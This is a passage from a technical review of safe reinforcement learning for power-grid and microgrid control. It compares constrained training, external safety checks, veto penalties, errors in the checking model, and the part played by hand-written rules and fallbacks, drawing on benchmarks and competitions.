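where $O_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if line $\ell$ exceeds its thermal limit and $D_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if the simulator has disconnected the line to protect it. The total over the episode has to stay below a fixed threshold. An appendix gives the two thresholds as 0 and 50 but assigns the zero to overloads, which contradicts the main text. The main text is probably right. A load-shedding episode ends at its first violation, so its cost can never exceed 2, and a threshold of 50 would have no effect. If the 50 belongs to overloads, a single line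 that overloads for two steps and then stays disconnected uses up the month's allowance in about four hours.

Marchesini and colleagues tested only one constrained algorithm, a Lagrangian version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning method). They ran it on the smallest grid, which has 14 substations and 20 lines, with just 50 topology actions available. Ordinary PPO kept this grid running for 74 per cent of an episode on average. The Lagrangian version never learned to control the grid and still exceeded the thresholds frequently. Its overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without a constraint.

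Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constrained problem is so hard to optimise that the agent never learns to run the grid well, which causes overloads. They did not test this, but it fits their other results. Even without constraints, two other standard algorithms survived for only 7 and 17 per cent of an episode, and a simple operators' rule helped all three algorithms far more than the constraints helped PPO. The discount factor may also have contributed. Tuning set it to $\gamma = 0.9$, at which an overload three hours after a switch counts about 2 per cent as much as an immediate one, so the agent has little reason to avoid it.

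A follow-up study, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), used several agents, each controlling part of the network, and reports a different kind of failure. Lagrangian agents on the 14-substation grid came reasonably close to satisfying the constraints but kept the grid running for very little of the time. The table gives average survival in four-week episodes on two years of test data.

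| Controller | No constraint | Load-shedding and islanding constraint | Overload constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents (MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO) | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| One agent (PPO) | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Doing nothing | 0.18 | – | – |

A survival of 0.04 is just over a day, whereas a controller that never operates a switch lasts five days. A grid that collapses after about a day has little time to accumulate overloads, so the low constraint costs mean less than they seem to. In the load-shedding column, an average of 0.19 implies that at most 19 per cent of episodes reached the end. The others ended early, which in this simulator happens only through unmet demand or islanding, the two events that the constraint forbids. Each such failure adds only 1 or 2 to the total cost, and no further cost is counted after the episode ends.

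These results count against one family of Lagrangian algorithms. They don't show that a check would have done better, since neither benchmark included one.

### A check on the same simulator

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) added a check in Grid2Op that simulates each proposed action a short way ahead and substitutes a conservative action if any line would exceed its limit. Over 30 episodes of at most 200 steps on a 14-node grid, PPO lasted an average of 164.3 steps without the check and 187.6 with it. The peak line loading, averaged over episodes, fell from 0.92 to 0.89 with the check. Random actions with the same check lasted 102.1 steps. When Malik forced a line out of service, the unchecked policy failed within 50 steps on average.

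The check helped, but some checked episodes still ended before step 200, less than 17 hours into the simulation. The results for the random policy contradict Malik's description of safety in this design as an invariant that holds whatever the quality of the policy. In the formal description, the check looks only one step ahead, which would not have been enough in the town's corridor.

The trial is also a weak test of penalties. Malik writes both that the reward penalises overloads and that it leaves out the safety constraints, so it is unclear how strongly the unchecked policy was trained to avoid overloads. The study also includes no Lagrangian agent.

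### A village microgrid with nested checks

The most informative comparison comes from a much smaller system. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at Hydro-Québec's research institute, simulates the power supply of a village with no connection to the main grid. The village draws between 180 and 540 kilowatts from a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel-burning generators. Every minute, the controller decides whether to start or stop a generator and how fast to charge or discharge the battery. It earns reward for saving fuel and sparing the battery, and a power shortage counts as a critical failure.

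This equipment has too many rules to fit comfortably into one check. A generator needs a 3-minute warm-up and a 5-minute cool-down, must run for at least 30 minutes once started, and may not average more than 70 per cent of its rated output over 48 hours of operation. The battery should stay between 10 and 90 per cent full. Nekoei and colleagues therefore nest the checks. Each device has its own, which corrects commands that would break that device's rules. A check one level up enforces the rules that bind the two generators together, such as the order in which they may start. (That order keeps the system compatible with the older rule-based controller, which can then take over if necessary.) The top-level check balances supply and demand for the whole village. Each level contains a "digital twin", a simulation of the levels below it that is kept up to date with sensor readings, so a command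 from the top already allows for what the devices can do.

The top-level check also has to look ahead. Suppose the village draws 400 kilowatts, the wind supplies 150 and one generator supplies 250, while the battery has 20 kilowatt-hours left, counting its emergency reserve. The controller proposes to stop the generator. The battery can replace the lost 250 kilowatts for the first minute, but it runs out in under five, and the generator cannot return to normal output for eight minutes. The starting order prevents the second generator from taking its place.

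To catch such cases, the check runs two simulations of the next nine minutes, one minute more than the longest possible blockage. In both, the controller carries out its proposal now and orders a generator to start at every later minute. The first simulates the worst case, in which demand rises and wind drops at the fastest rates on record while the battery discharges at full power, with emergency reserves available. The second holds demand and wind constant but forbids the use of reserves. If either predicts a shortage, the check moves the command one step towards safety, from "stop" to "leave as it is" or from "leave as it is" to "start". The check does not use the weather and demand forecasts that the policy receives, so a bad forecast cannot weaken the guarantee.

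Nekoei and colleagues trained each type of agent with ten random seeds and tested it on 100 days, ten from each month between February and November. With every check in place, no agent broke any constraint. The learned policy used 24 per cent less fuel than a rule-based controller from current industrial practice, with similar battery wear. The industrial controller always keeps one generator running and has few problems even without the look-ahead check, but it uses more fuel because a running generator burns at least 40 litres an hour outside its start-up and shutdown routines. The look-ahead check makes it safe to switch off the last generator, but the policy still has to learn when doing so saves fuel. A random policy with the same checks also stayed within every limit but scored badly on cost.

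To compare the checks with penalties, the researchers removed the nine-minute look-ahead and kept the other checks. An agent trained with a penalty for shortages still caused some shortages in testing. It also burned more fuel than the checked agent and wore the battery slightly more. The Lagrangian agent had no shortages, but it also burned more fuel than the checked agent. The results appear only as points on a chart, so the exact size of the differences is unclear.

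The Lagrangian result is good evidence that constrained training can meet a hard limit on a realistic problem. It does not show that a trained policy needs no checks, because device-level checks were still correcting the policy's commands. The paper implies, but does not explicitly state, that this agent ran without the look-ahead check.

Two features of the trial favour the external check. First, the digital twin matched the simulated equipment exactly, so the trial did not test the check with an inaccurate twin. Nekoei and colleagues defend the exact match on the ground that precise sensors exist for batteries, generators and turbines. Second, the data cover a single year, with training episodes starting at random times in the same year as the test days. A gust or a surge in demand faster than any in that year would fall outside both the training and the worst case that the check assumes.

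### Whether training should punish vetoes

The microgrid trial also compared agents that lost reward after each veto with agents that trained behind the same check without a penalty. The penalized agents did worse. They became overcautious and kept generators running longer, which reduced the chance of a veto but increased the fuel bill. They also charged the battery more. Nekoei and colleagues think this is because a veto is harder for the agent to predict than a shortage.

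An older benchmark, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), had found the opposite. It compared three ways for a check to intervene. If a controller tried to open a line in the town's corridor, the three would work as follows.

- Masking removes "open the line" from the list of options before the policy chooses.
- Replacement lets the policy choose, then substitutes a different safe action, either at random or from a fixed fail-safe controller.
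- Projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the proposal, as a safety layer does.

The benchmark used two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each. Every checked agent stayed safe throughout training. Agents without a check kept breaking limits even after their performance had levelled off, but they had no explicit penalty for unsafe actions, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how well penalties work. Replacement earned the highest reward on average and overrode the policy less often than projection did. When Krasowski and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward at every override, performance improved and overrides became rarer under both replacement and projection.

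The difference probably comes from how close the best behaviour is to the limit of what the check allows. A quadrotor hovering at its target is in the middle of its safe set, so avoiding vetoes also helps it earn reward. A microgrid is cheapest to run with its generators off, which is close to the limit. Its check also assumes the worst possible weather, so many vetoes block actions that would have turned out well, and a penalty teaches the policy to avoid those too. A transmission grid resembles the microgrid because operators want to use as much of each line's capacity as they safely can. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a veto penalty may need careful tuning, or fail, in other settings.

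Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy can eventually do without its shield. To test this, researchers would have to remove the shield and count the violations, because fewer vetoes during training don't show that the policy no longer needs it.

The benchmark also revealed weaknesses in projection. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the researchers had to reuse an earlier solution or switch to a fail-safe controller. Projection also puts the system at the edge of the safe region, which leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a power-system projection layer that still allowed voltage errors of up to about 1 per cent of the nominal value. These errors were well within the permitted band of 5 per cent, but the review concludes that such a layer gives no hard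 guarantee without a fallback.

Projection doesn't suit topology control, and masking can be slow because its computing time grows with the number of possible actions. RL2Grid's 36-substation grid has 66,978 possible actions. If each power-flow calculation took 10 milliseconds, testing them all would take 11 minutes, more than twice the time between decisions. Replacement needs only one calculation, to test the proposed action, as long as a safe substitute is already known.

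### Learned constraints that held

Penalties did better in a power-grid study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) trained policies for the seconds after a short circuit, when voltage collapses and operators may have to disconnect customers to restore it. A standard requires voltage to return to 80 per cent of nominal within 0.33 seconds, 90 per cent within 0.5 and 95 per cent within 1.5. The team simulated a 39-node grid and used no external check.

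One of the two methods is Lagrangian, with a simple rule for the multiplier: double it after any violation and halve it otherwise. The other adds a barrier function to the reward, a penalty that grows without limit as the voltage approaches its bound. Just after a fault, it is

$$B = \sum_i \frac{1}{(V_i - 0.7)^2}$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage at node $i$ as a fraction of its nominal value. After a fault at one node, a policy trained with the ordinary reward left several voltages below the standard. Both constrained policies met it at all four monitored nodes. They also coped with a fault at a node where training had never placed one.

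That is limited evidence for learned constraints. Training used nine fault scenarios, the main test repeated one of them, and only one test used an unfamiliar fault. The ordinary reward already penalised low voltage, so the result mostly shows that a well-designed penalty works better than a poor one.

Vu and colleagues go further and argue that the barrier function makes violations almost impossible. They reason that a policy with a finite expected reward cannot reach the bound, where the penalty is infinite. The argument fails for a controller that acts in discrete steps, because the voltage can jump from one side of the bound to the other without landing on it. The barrier penalty is 100 both for a node at 0.8 and for a node at 0.6, which is already in violation, so only the ordinary part of the reward differs between them.

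*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) gives constrained training better information by including a differentiable power-flow model of a distribution network. Because the model is differentiable, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in a device's action would change the voltages and flows, rather than learning this by trial and error. A Lagrangian-type method then adjusts the policies. In operation, each device acts on its own measurements without communicating with anything else. A central check of the whole network's flows would require communication, so learned constraints may be more practical for large numbers of small devices. The network's physics shapes the policy during training, but nothing tests an individual action before a device carries it out.

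### What a clean test record can establish

In the microgrid trial, a Lagrangian policy avoided shortages as reliably as an externally checked policy on the same system, which partly meets the condition for refuting the first lesson. Yun and colleagues' high-penalty quadrotor policies came close to doing the same. Training can therefore sometimes enforce a hard limit, but the failures on Grid2Op show that it often doesn't. They also show that an agent may satisfy a badly counted constraint by failing early.

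The condition also required the trained policy to still work under outages and demand patterns absent from its training. Vu and colleagues tested their policy on one unfamiliar fault, and Nekoei and colleagues drew their training and test days from the same year. Tabas and Zhang's penalty-trained controller failed a test of this kind.

Even a perfect test record leaves considerable doubt about a controller's risk of shortages. If a controller completes $n$ independent days without a shortage, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on its daily risk is about $3/n$. For 100 days, the bound is 3 per cent, or about 11 days with shortages a year. Using ten training seeds doesn't lower the bound much, because all ten policies faced the same weather, and ten consecutive days in March are not independent. Nekoei and colleagues would need about 11,000 independent days without a shortage, or thirty years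 of data, to show by testing alone that shortages happen less than once in ten years.

The checked policy also completed the 100 test days without a violation, and there is an argument that it would be safe on other days too. Its look-ahead covers every combination of demand and wind that changes no faster than in the historical record, including combinations that have never occurred. In the microgrid, its fuel bill was lower than either penalty-trained agent's. But the argument depends on the digital twin correctly predicting how much power each device will deliver over the next nine minutes. The twin was never wrong in this trial, so the trial did not show how the policy performs when those predictions are wrong.

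## Trials in which the checking model is wrong

Researchers can test how a check performs with a wrong model by giving the check one model and simulating the grid with another. They have done this with simplified equations, incorrect line data, poor forecasts and faulty measurements, some more thoroughly than others.

### Simplified physics

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *SAVER*, put a safety layer on a policy that controls voltage in a 13-node distribution network. Every six seconds the policy sets the reactive power of devices such as solar inverters. The layer corrects any setting that would push a voltage more than 5 per cent from nominal, according to a linear approximation:

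$$v = v_0 + Rp + Xq$$

Here $v$ is the list of node voltages, $v_0$ the voltage at the substation, and $p$ and $q$ the active and reactive power injected at each node. The matrices $R$ and $X$ come from the resistance and reactance of the lines. The approximation ignores the power that lines lose as heat. Chen and colleagues calculated the resulting voltages with the full power-flow equations, so the checking model differed from the simulated grid.

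Voltages were outside the band 10.82 per cent of the time under the unchecked policy and 0.01 per cent of the time with the layer, which used about 19 per cent more reactive power. The remaining violations may come from the approximation or from moments when no available setting would have helped. The comparison somewhat favours the layer because the unchecked policy's reward had no separate penalty for leaving the band. The test also covered only one day, in 14,420 steps of six seconds.

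The direction of the error also helped. Losses along a line lower the voltage at its far end, so a model that ignores them predicts voltages slightly too high. The danger on this network was midday solar power pushing voltages above the upper limit, so an overestimate only made the check more cautious.

Hou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks*, used a similar approximation on an 18-node residential network. Voltages there sag in the afternoon and at night, so an overestimate can hide a violation of the lower limit. The researchers therefore tightened both voltage limits by a margin $\epsilon$, which they chose by comparing the approximation with actual voltages over a year of data. The largest error was 0.00163 of nominal voltage on this network and 0.00188 on one with 124 nodes.

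With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the policy broke limits during training. With 0.002 it broke none, either in training or on 30 unseen test days. A margin of 0.005 also prevented violations but made performance about 5 per cent worse. The formulas subtract $\epsilon$ from the squared voltage limit, where 0.002 corresponds to only about 0.001 of voltage, so the margin covers the largest errors only if Hou and colleagues measured those in squared units too. A small margin was enough because the approximation is good. Even if 0.002 is treated as voltage rather than squared voltage, a margin of that size at each end takes up only 4 per cent of the permitted band.

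In the same trial, one of the competing policies had a safety layer with a poor linear model, built from data on random actions instead of the line data. This policy broke limits in 19 time steps on average, compared with 15 for the same learning algorithm without a safety layer. The difference is within the spread of the results, but the layer didn't help.

Transmission grids may be harder to approximate. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) compared the standard DC approximation with full power flow and found large errors on the Pegase2869 test grid. A version that starts from a full solution of the grid's current state was far more accurate. A check that screens topology actions with the plain DC equations may therefore need a much wider margin than Hou and colleagues needed.

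### Wrong line data

Chen and colleagues' layer needs the resistance and reactance of every line. They suggest estimating these from past measurements, but leave to future work how much to tighten the voltage band to allow for errors in the estimates. Later studies have deliberately put wrong line data into the model.

The clearest measurements come from *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), which describes a check for grid commands proposed by a language model. A random generator stood in for the language model and proposed actions on a 14-node grid. The check predicted each action's effect with DC power flow and had no safety margin. Rafy then changed the grid without updating the check, altering the loads at random in one experiment and lowering every line's thermal limit in another. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the check approved.

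| Size of error | Each load off by up to this much, in either direction | Every line's true limit lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Rafy attributes the gap between the columns to the direction of the errors. Random errors in the loads partly cancel in the flow on any one line, whereas limits that are all set too high make the check too lenient on every line. In the town's corridor, suppose the check uses the rated 80 megawatts per line but the lines can carry only 64. With 150 megawatts flowing through the corridor, it would approve opening a line because it calculates a loading of 0.94, when the true loading is 1.17.

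Lowering the check's limits by 20 per cent would eliminate this error. But if the original ratings were right, the check would restrict the two remaining lines to 128 megawatts instead of 160. Rafy regards the choice between these risks as a matter of operating policy.

A learned controller could do worse than these figures suggest because it tends to work close to the limit. In Rafy's main experiment, the generator drew its unsafe proposals from the eight most severe options available. If it did the same here, many of them would have failed even a lenient check.

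Smaller, unsystematic errors in line data can also do harm. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) used the layout of a real German low-voltage grid with simulated future demand. Their controller could observe and adjust only 10 per cent of the nodes. A trained classifier decided whether a limit was being broken anywhere, and if so, a learned policy reduced solar output or the demand from car chargers and heat pumps. The study does not test a power-flow check, because its checker is the learned classifier, but both the classifier and the policy learn from a simulated grid that can be wrong.

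With accurate line data, the controller reduced the total size of violations by 98.9 per cent and left 60 of 726 problem cases unresolved. Hoppe and colleagues then trained it on a grid whose line parameters had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. On the true grid, this controller reduced the total size of violations by 79.6 per cent and left 301 cases unresolved. The classifier missed 9.2 per cent of violations, up from 0.3 per cent.

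The errors in individual lines were random, but they did not average out over time because the same wrong resistances applied at every time step. Hoppe and colleagues infer that the altered grid happened to have higher minimum voltages than the real one, so the controller learned to intervene too little. They appear to have tested only one altered grid, and a different set of random errors might have made the controller overcautious instead.

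### Protecting against a family of error distributions

Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control in Active Distribution Systems*, build their filter, a kind of safety layer, on line data they know to be wrong. Before using the filter, they collect 50 differences between predicted and actual voltages, currents and power flows, and use these to decide how far to tighten each limit.

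Fifty records may not be representative, so Nguyen and Choi require the limits to hold with at least 90 per cent probability under every error distribution close enough to the recorded one. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves.

For example, suppose that two of 50 recorded flow errors exceed 4 megawatts and three more equal 3.5. A margin of 4 megawatts fails in 4 per cent of the records, which is acceptable. Moving the three records at 3.5 just past 4 raises the failure rate to 10 per cent and shifts the distribution by a distance of $3 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.03$ megawatts. The 4-megawatt margin is therefore enough if the family includes only distributions within 0.03 megawatts of the records. For a larger family, the filter needs a wider margin.

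In the trial, the true line parameters varied around the model's values with a spread of 0.3, presumably a standard deviation of 30 per cent. On a 33-node network, the filtered agent broke limits 5.3 times on average during training, but it never broke a voltage limit. An unfiltered agent broke limits 1,086 times, and one trained with constraints broke them 1,029 times. Results on a 123-node network were similar. On the smaller network, the filter took 0.015 seconds per decision, and power losses were 0.7 per cent higher than with the unfiltered agent. On the larger network, it took 0.046 seconds, and losses were 3.6 per cent higher.

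This is the best evidence that a rough model can be enough. The parameter errors were much larger than those in Hoppe and colleagues' trial, yet few violations remained because the margin was based on the size of the observed errors. This qualifies the second lesson, since a check can tolerate a bad model if someone knows how large its errors are.

Nguyen and Choi did not test the filter with the wrong model and no margin, so it is unclear how many violations the margin prevented. They recorded the errors while the agent acted at random, and a trained policy may produce different ones. They also assumed a known, fixed network layout. All three trained agents completed ten test days without a violation, so the filter's measured benefit came only during training.

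### Forecast error

A look-ahead check also depends on forecasts of demand and of solar and wind output. *CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) describes a software library that builds a safeguard automatically from the model of a power system. The library treats each forecast as a range and looks for an action that keeps the system within its limits across the whole range. By default, it sets the width of the range from the difference between the forecast and the value that later occurs. Only a simulator can supply that difference in advance, so an operator would have to estimate it and might choose too narrow a range.

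Eichelbeck and colleagues' published experiment used perfect forecasts. A tutorial for CommonPower varies the forecasts in a simulated house with a solar panel and a battery. It compares a safeguarded learned policy with a controller that repeatedly optimises over the next 12 hours. With perfect forecasts, a week's electricity cost €6.30 under the optimising controller and €9.62 under the learned policy. When the forecasts repeated the previous day's values, the optimising controller's cost rose to €8.54 and the learned policy's fell to €9.44.

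Poor forecasts removed most of the optimising controller's advantage but barely changed the learned policy's bill. One possible reason is that each learned policy had trained with the kind of forecast it later received, so it could learn how much to rely on such forecasts. The tutorial warns that a valid comparison would need a longer period and several training seeds.

These results measure cost and are almost no evidence about safety. The limit that matters in this house is on the battery's charge, which in the model depends only on how much the controller charges or discharges it, so a wrong forecast of sunshine raises the electricity bill but can't overfill the battery.

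*Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) varied forecast error more systematically, in six steps from 0 to 25 per cent, for controllers that restore supply after an outage. Larger errors slowed learning and made rewards more variable. These results too measure performance, not how often a check would approve an unsafe action. The microgrid check described earlier does not depend on forecast accuracy, because it assumes the fastest changes on record instead of using forecasts.

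### Imperfect measurement

Ordinary sensor noise seems to do less damage than wrong line data. When Hoppe and colleagues added noise based on the manufacturer's stated accuracy, their controller still reduced violations by 98.8 per cent, and the classifier missed 1.2 per cent of them. The load errors in Rafy's trial also had a smaller effect than the wrong line limits. In both trials the errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, whereas a sensor that always reads low would be more like a wrong line limit.

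Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, studied the effect of giving a controller the wrong loads. They used a simplified grid with 36 substations and a fixed rule that set generation to match the load it was given. A battery absorbed any difference between generation and the true load until it was full or empty, after which the run could end. The grid lasted an average of 1,337 five-minute steps with uncorrected load forecasts and 2,540 with the true loads.

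Hu and colleagues also tested a filter that corrects the load estimates. It keeps 50 estimates of every load, shifts them as the forecast changes, pulls them towards new noisy measurements, and passes their average to the controller. The filter reduced the typical error per load by only 20 per cent, from 7.10 to 5.67 megawatts, but average survival rose to 2,261 steps. Individual runs varied widely, and there were only 15 scenarios.

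Learned policies were much less sensitive to the quality of the load information. Hu and colleagues trained five policies on true loads, froze them, and ran each with all three kinds of load information. All 75 runs under the usual range of loads reached the maximum of 3,000 steps, although better load information still increased the reward. With uncorrected loads in the same environment, a simple matching rule had lasted only 679 steps on average.

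The battery probably explains much of this difference. Training rewarded the learned policies for keeping it near half full, and their inputs included its true charge and the true loading of every line. A hand-written rule that used true loads and steered the battery towards half full reached 3,000 steps in every scenario, while the version that ignored the battery averaged 2,106. A reserve and accurate feedback can therefore make up for a poor estimate of the load. This somewhat supports the idea that a policy's training can compensate for errors, although these trials included no external check.

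### Testing a check on its own simulator

Safe-learning papers commonly test a check on the same simulator that the check uses for prediction, as the microgrid and quadrotor trials did, though no survey appears to have counted how many do. By default, CommonPower runs the simulation with the safeguard's own equations. Users can substitute different ones, and the tutorial shows how to add charging losses that the safeguard's model leaves out.

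Grid2Op is a partial exception. Malik's check, for example, was tested in Grid2Op and predicts by simulating forward. Grid2Op's look-ahead function predicts the next state with some error, according to *HUGO* (2024), a study of topology control. In the first of RTE's competitions, described in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the forecasts available to agents had 5 per cent random noise. Such trials test a check against some forecast error, but not against wrong line data.

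Rafy ran 500 trials in which the check and the grid used the same model, and the check stopped all 421 unsafe proposals. Rafy takes this as confirmation that the software applies its own rules correctly, and treats the experiments with mismatched models as the main evidence of robustness.

### Margins that follow the measured error

A check can measure its own error by comparing each prediction with what the sensors report after the action. Conformal prediction is a simple way to turn such records into a margin. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) states the rule for $K$ past errors $R_1, \dots, R_K$ and an acceptable failure probability $\gamma$:

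$$\bar{R} = \text{Quantile}_{1-\gamma}(R_1, \dots, R_K, \infty)$$

The next error is then at most $\bar{R}$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$. With 99 past errors and $\gamma = 0.05$, the margin is the 95th smallest. The infinite value in the list prevents false confidence when there is too little data. For $\gamma = 0.001$, a check with fewer than 999 past errors gets an infinite margin and has to reject everything.

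The rule works for any shape of error distribution, but it requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new season, a rebuilt substation or a retrained policy can break this condition. Using only recent records lets the margin adapt, but with a delay. Suppose a check keeps the last 999 errors, none above 3 megawatts, and sets $\gamma = 0.01$. If every new error is 7 megawatts, the margin stays at 3 or less until the tenth bad prediction, which takes 50 minutes at one prediction every five minutes. Widening the margin after a single miss would be faster, but would waste capacity after every isolated sensor fault.

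The controller in *Robust Online Voltage Control with an Unknown Grid Topology* (2022) handles an unknown network layout by keeping a set of all the grid models that are consistent with its measurements. Suppose that injecting a certain amount of reactive power would raise a node's voltage by 0.01 under one layout and 0.03 under another, and that unmodelled disturbances can change the result by at most 0.005. A measured rise of 0.028 would then rule out the first layout. The set shrinks as measurements arrive, and the controller chooses actions that allow for the remaining uncertainty.

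A later version, *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology* (2023), can also use partial knowledge of the network and worked in simulations with both linear and nonlinear physics. Its theorem guarantees that voltages reach the safe range within a finite time, but not that they never leave it, because the controller may make mistakes while it is still learning the network's layout.

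Comparing predicted with measured flows can't reveal every error. If a line's thermal limit is lower than the check assumes, the line may overheat even when the flow predictions are perfect. The records would therefore not show this error, which was the most damaging one in Rafy's experiments. Detecting it would require a separate measurement, such as the line's temperature or sag.

A wider margin can also make the check reject every available action. Suppose one line in the town's corridor is out and the other two carry 75 megawatts each, against a limit of 80. With a margin of 5 megawatts, this state just passes. With a margin of 8, it fails before the policy has proposed anything, and opening another line would put more load on the last one. The outcome then depends on the fallback.

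## How much of the safety comes from rules and fallbacks

A grid controller that performs well in trials usually combines a trained network, a simulator that tests the network's proposed actions, hand-written rules, and a fallback for when a proposed action fails. You can't tell from the overall score which part accounts for the good performance. Researchers can find out by comparing controllers built from different parts on the same grid, as RTE's competitions did, or by testing one controller with a part removed.

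### The 2020 competition

RTE's competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020 attracted more than 300 participants and had two tracks. On the robustness track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the adaptability track, the share of wind and solar power differed from the shares in the training data. Each entry had to run the grid through 24 weeks. An entry scored 0 for lasting as long as a controller that does nothing, 80 for keeping the grid running all week, and up to 20 more for cutting costs, though no entry earned any of those 20.

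*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten best entries on each track. Every entry simulated actions before taking them, including the eight on one track and nine on the other that used reinforcement learning. The organisers say the reinforcement learning teams did this because they "did not totally trust RL only decisions". Every entry also used expert rules, such as doing nothing when no line is near its limit, reconnecting a lost line as soon as possible, and returning to the original layout when conditions allow.

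A team called kunjietang came second on the adaptability track without any learning. Its program simulated an ordered list of 200 topology actions and picked a suitable one. It scored 49.32, against 51.06 for the winner, a learned agent from the Chinese technology company Baidu. A similar program came fifth on the robustness track.

Baidu won the robustness track by a much larger margin, 59.26 to 46.89. Its team had gained about ten points shortly before the deadline by switching to an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to the network's weights and keeps those that improve the result. Huawei's team, the runner-up, also reported a gain from learning. Its rule-based program scored between 40 and 45, a network trained to imitate that program scored about 40, and further training by reinforcement learning raised the network's score to nearly 50.

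Marot and colleagues conclude that simulation was essential, but that discovering robust actions and learning to plan sequences of them made the biggest difference. In their best example, the opponent cut a major high-voltage line at six o'clock on a simulated December morning. Baidu's agent kept the grid running for the next four hours with 20 actions, some in sequences of three to five that human operators would find hard to work out. It then failed after another attack, which the organisers thought a person could probably have handled.

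The organisers judged finished entries and did not remove the learned part from any of them. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, came closer to doing so. They improved Huawei's rule-based program by adding 300 actions chosen to keep the grid stable even if it lost another line, and a rule that returns substations to their original layout whenever the highest line loading is below 0.8. They then ran each version on the robustness track's test weeks with 30 random seeds.

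The original program scored 38.44 on average. The extra actions raised this to 41.88, and the simple rule for restoring the layout raised it by another seven points, to 48.90. A reinforcement-learning agent with the same actions and rules scored 49.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85). Replacing the program's exhaustive search with a learned policy therefore saved computing time but added almost nothing to the score.

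A single agent's scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of four to five points, so Kunjietang's deficit of 1.74 points could be luck. Scores may vary less, though, on a track without the opponent's attacks. Baidu's 12-point lead on the robustness track is harder to attribute to luck. Lehna and colleagues did not test Baidu's agent, and their own agents choose one action at a time, so their result does not show whether learning to plan longer sequences of actions adds any benefit.

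### Rules about when to act

In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues tested two of the competition's common rules separately. Their "idle" rule prevents the agent from acting while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit. Their "recovery" rule undoes earlier switching during those periods, one substation at a time.

On the 14-substation grid, the idle rule raised PPO's average survival from 0.74 to 0.99 of a month. For DQN, a method that learns a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value, survival rose from 0.07 to 0.86. The recovery rule helped both almost as much.

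The gains are so large partly because a learned agent can do a lot of damage when nothing is wrong. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, found that a controller that never acted kept a 14-substation grid running for an average of 847 five-minute steps out of 8,064, while a DQN agent lasted 89. The idle rule removes most opportunities for such harm. It also changes what the agent learns, because training concentrates on the stressed states where decisions matter. RL2Grid applied its rules during training as well, so the results don't show how much an already trained agent would gain from them.

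On the larger grids, the best survival with either rule was 0.29, for PPO with the recovery rule on a grid with 36 substations. A rule about when to leave the switches alone does not help the agent choose the right switch once a line is overloaded.

Simulation can provide much of the safety without any learning. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) tested a "greedy" controller that simulated the available actions one step ahead and chose the best. On the 14-substation grid, the greedy controller and the paper's learned controller both completed all five test weeks, while PPO lasted about five-sixths of a week on average. On the 36-substation grid, the greedy controller earned 6 per cent more reward than the learned one, but took 184 milliseconds per step instead of 0.9.

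The comparison on the 118-substation grid did not include the greedy method. The best controller there was an adaptation of a 2023 competition winner with built-in safety rules. It lasted an average of 718 of 2,017 steps, compared with 435 for Dogoulis and Cordy's controller and 113 for PPO. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap between their controller and the best one to limiting theirs to one action at a time on a benchmark that permits several.

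Planning several actions ahead also helps. Zetto and colleagues used tree search, which simulates branching sequences of actions and follows the most promising ones. Their best version survived 98.4 per cent of the maximum time on the 14-substation grid. In a separate comparison, search without any learned guidance reached 7,220 steps, while search guided by a learned policy and a hand-written estimate of each grid state's value reached 7,250. The unguided version still involved some learning, because it trained a network on the actions that the search had found. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

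### Removing the fallback or the network

The most useful ablation comes from de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*. They trained a network to copy two rule-based controllers on a 14-substation grid. One was a greedy controller like the one above. The other, the N-1 controller, searched for actions that would let the grid survive the loss of another line, and acted greedily if it found none. All the controllers stayed idle while the highest loading was below 0.97.

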